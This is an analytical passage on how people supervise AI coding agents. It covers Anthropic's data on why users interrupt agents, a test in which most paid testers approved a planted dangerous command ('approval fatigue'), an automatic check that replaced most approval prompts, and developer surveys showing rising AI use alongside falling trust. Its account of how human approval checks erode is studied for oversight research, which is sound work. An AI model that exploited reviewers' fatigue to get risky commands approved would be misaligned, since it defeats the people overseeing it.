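Users' reasons for interrupting agents show a little more about their objections. For *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026), Anthropic used its model Claude to sort 500,000 interruptions by cause. Users most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or corrections (32 per cent), which could include objections to the agent's approach. In another 17 per cent of cases, the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. When the agent itself stopped, it was most often to offer a choice between approaches (35 per cent). Offering a choice could prevent some mismatches that would otherwise lead to a rejection.

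The 97 per cent approval rate for commands is poor evidence of trust. Most commands are harmless, so approving them is usually right, but many users may be doing so without reading them. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls this "approval fatigue".

The company tested it with 1,053 paid testers, each of whom saw one obviously dangerous command in place of an ordinary one. Only 13.6 per cent refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 per cent when the command appeared early in a session and about 5 per cent when it appeared after 50 or more prompts. The testers could read the command on the screen, so hidden workings can't explain why most of them approved it.

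These testers were not working on their own projects and had less to lose than real users. Anthropic also published the result to support a product change that replaced most prompts with an automatic check, which blocked 89 per cent of the same commands. But low stakes alone don't easily explain the decline over a session, since the stakes were low from the start.

Experienced users check less in advance and interrupt the agent more often. In the February data, new users let the agent run without any approvals in about 20 per cent of sessions, while people with 750 sessions did so in over 40 per cent. Interruptions rose from 5 per cent of turns among people with about 10 sessions to about 9 per cent among more experienced users. Anthropic sees this as a change in how people supervise the agent, which is plausible. The comparison may also reflect who keeps using the tool, because people who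 dislike it are unlikely to reach 750 sessions.

### More use and less trust

Programmers' stated trust fell while their use of AI grew. Stack Overflow's *Developers remain willing but reluctant to use AI* (2025) presents a survey of more than 49,000 developers by the question-and-answer site. The first two rows below come from The Decoder's *Developers rely on AI tools more than ever, but trust is slipping*, and the third from The Letter Two's *Developer Confidence in AI Is Dropping, Even as Use Rises* (2025):

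| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| **Use AI tools or plan to** | 76% | 84% |
| **Trust their accuracy** | 43% | 33% |
| **Distrust their accuracy** | 31% | 46% |

In 2025, 84 per cent of developers surveyed used or planned to use AI tools, and 46 per cent distrusted the tools' accuracy. If the same people answered both questions, at least 30 per cent used or planned to use tools whose accuracy they distrusted, because the two shares add up to 130 per cent.

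This is evidence against the strong claim that people will not use a machine if they cannot see how it works. It is much weaker evidence against the claim that opacity makes people rely on a machine less. Nobody knows how many developers would use these tools, or how much of the code they would keep, if they could see exactly how a model had produced it. Palod and colleagues varied what people could see while keeping the model the same, and people who saw only the answer accepted fewer of the correct answers.

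Developers who use a tool also don't have to rely on everything it produces. A developer may ask an agent for code every day and rewrite half of it. She can often run the code to see whether it works without knowing how the model arrived at it, much as the lung radiologists could check a circled spot against the scan. A tool can be useful even to people who don't trust it if its output is easy to check.

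Usefulness is therefore a likely reason for the growth, but the survey figures don't establish it. Some developers may use AI because an employer or colleague expects it. According to The Decoder, most of those surveyed spent more time fixing AI-generated code than they had expected, so the tools may save less time than people hoped. The evidence for habit is more direct, but it comes from permission prompts and shows how people stop checking an agent they already use, rather than why they started using it.

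The fall in trust may have little to do with opacity either. The survey question was about accuracy, which developers can judge from the code they get back. By 2025, more developers had tried the models and found mistakes, but the models had not suddenly become more opaque since 2024. For some developers, lower trust may have been better calibrated.
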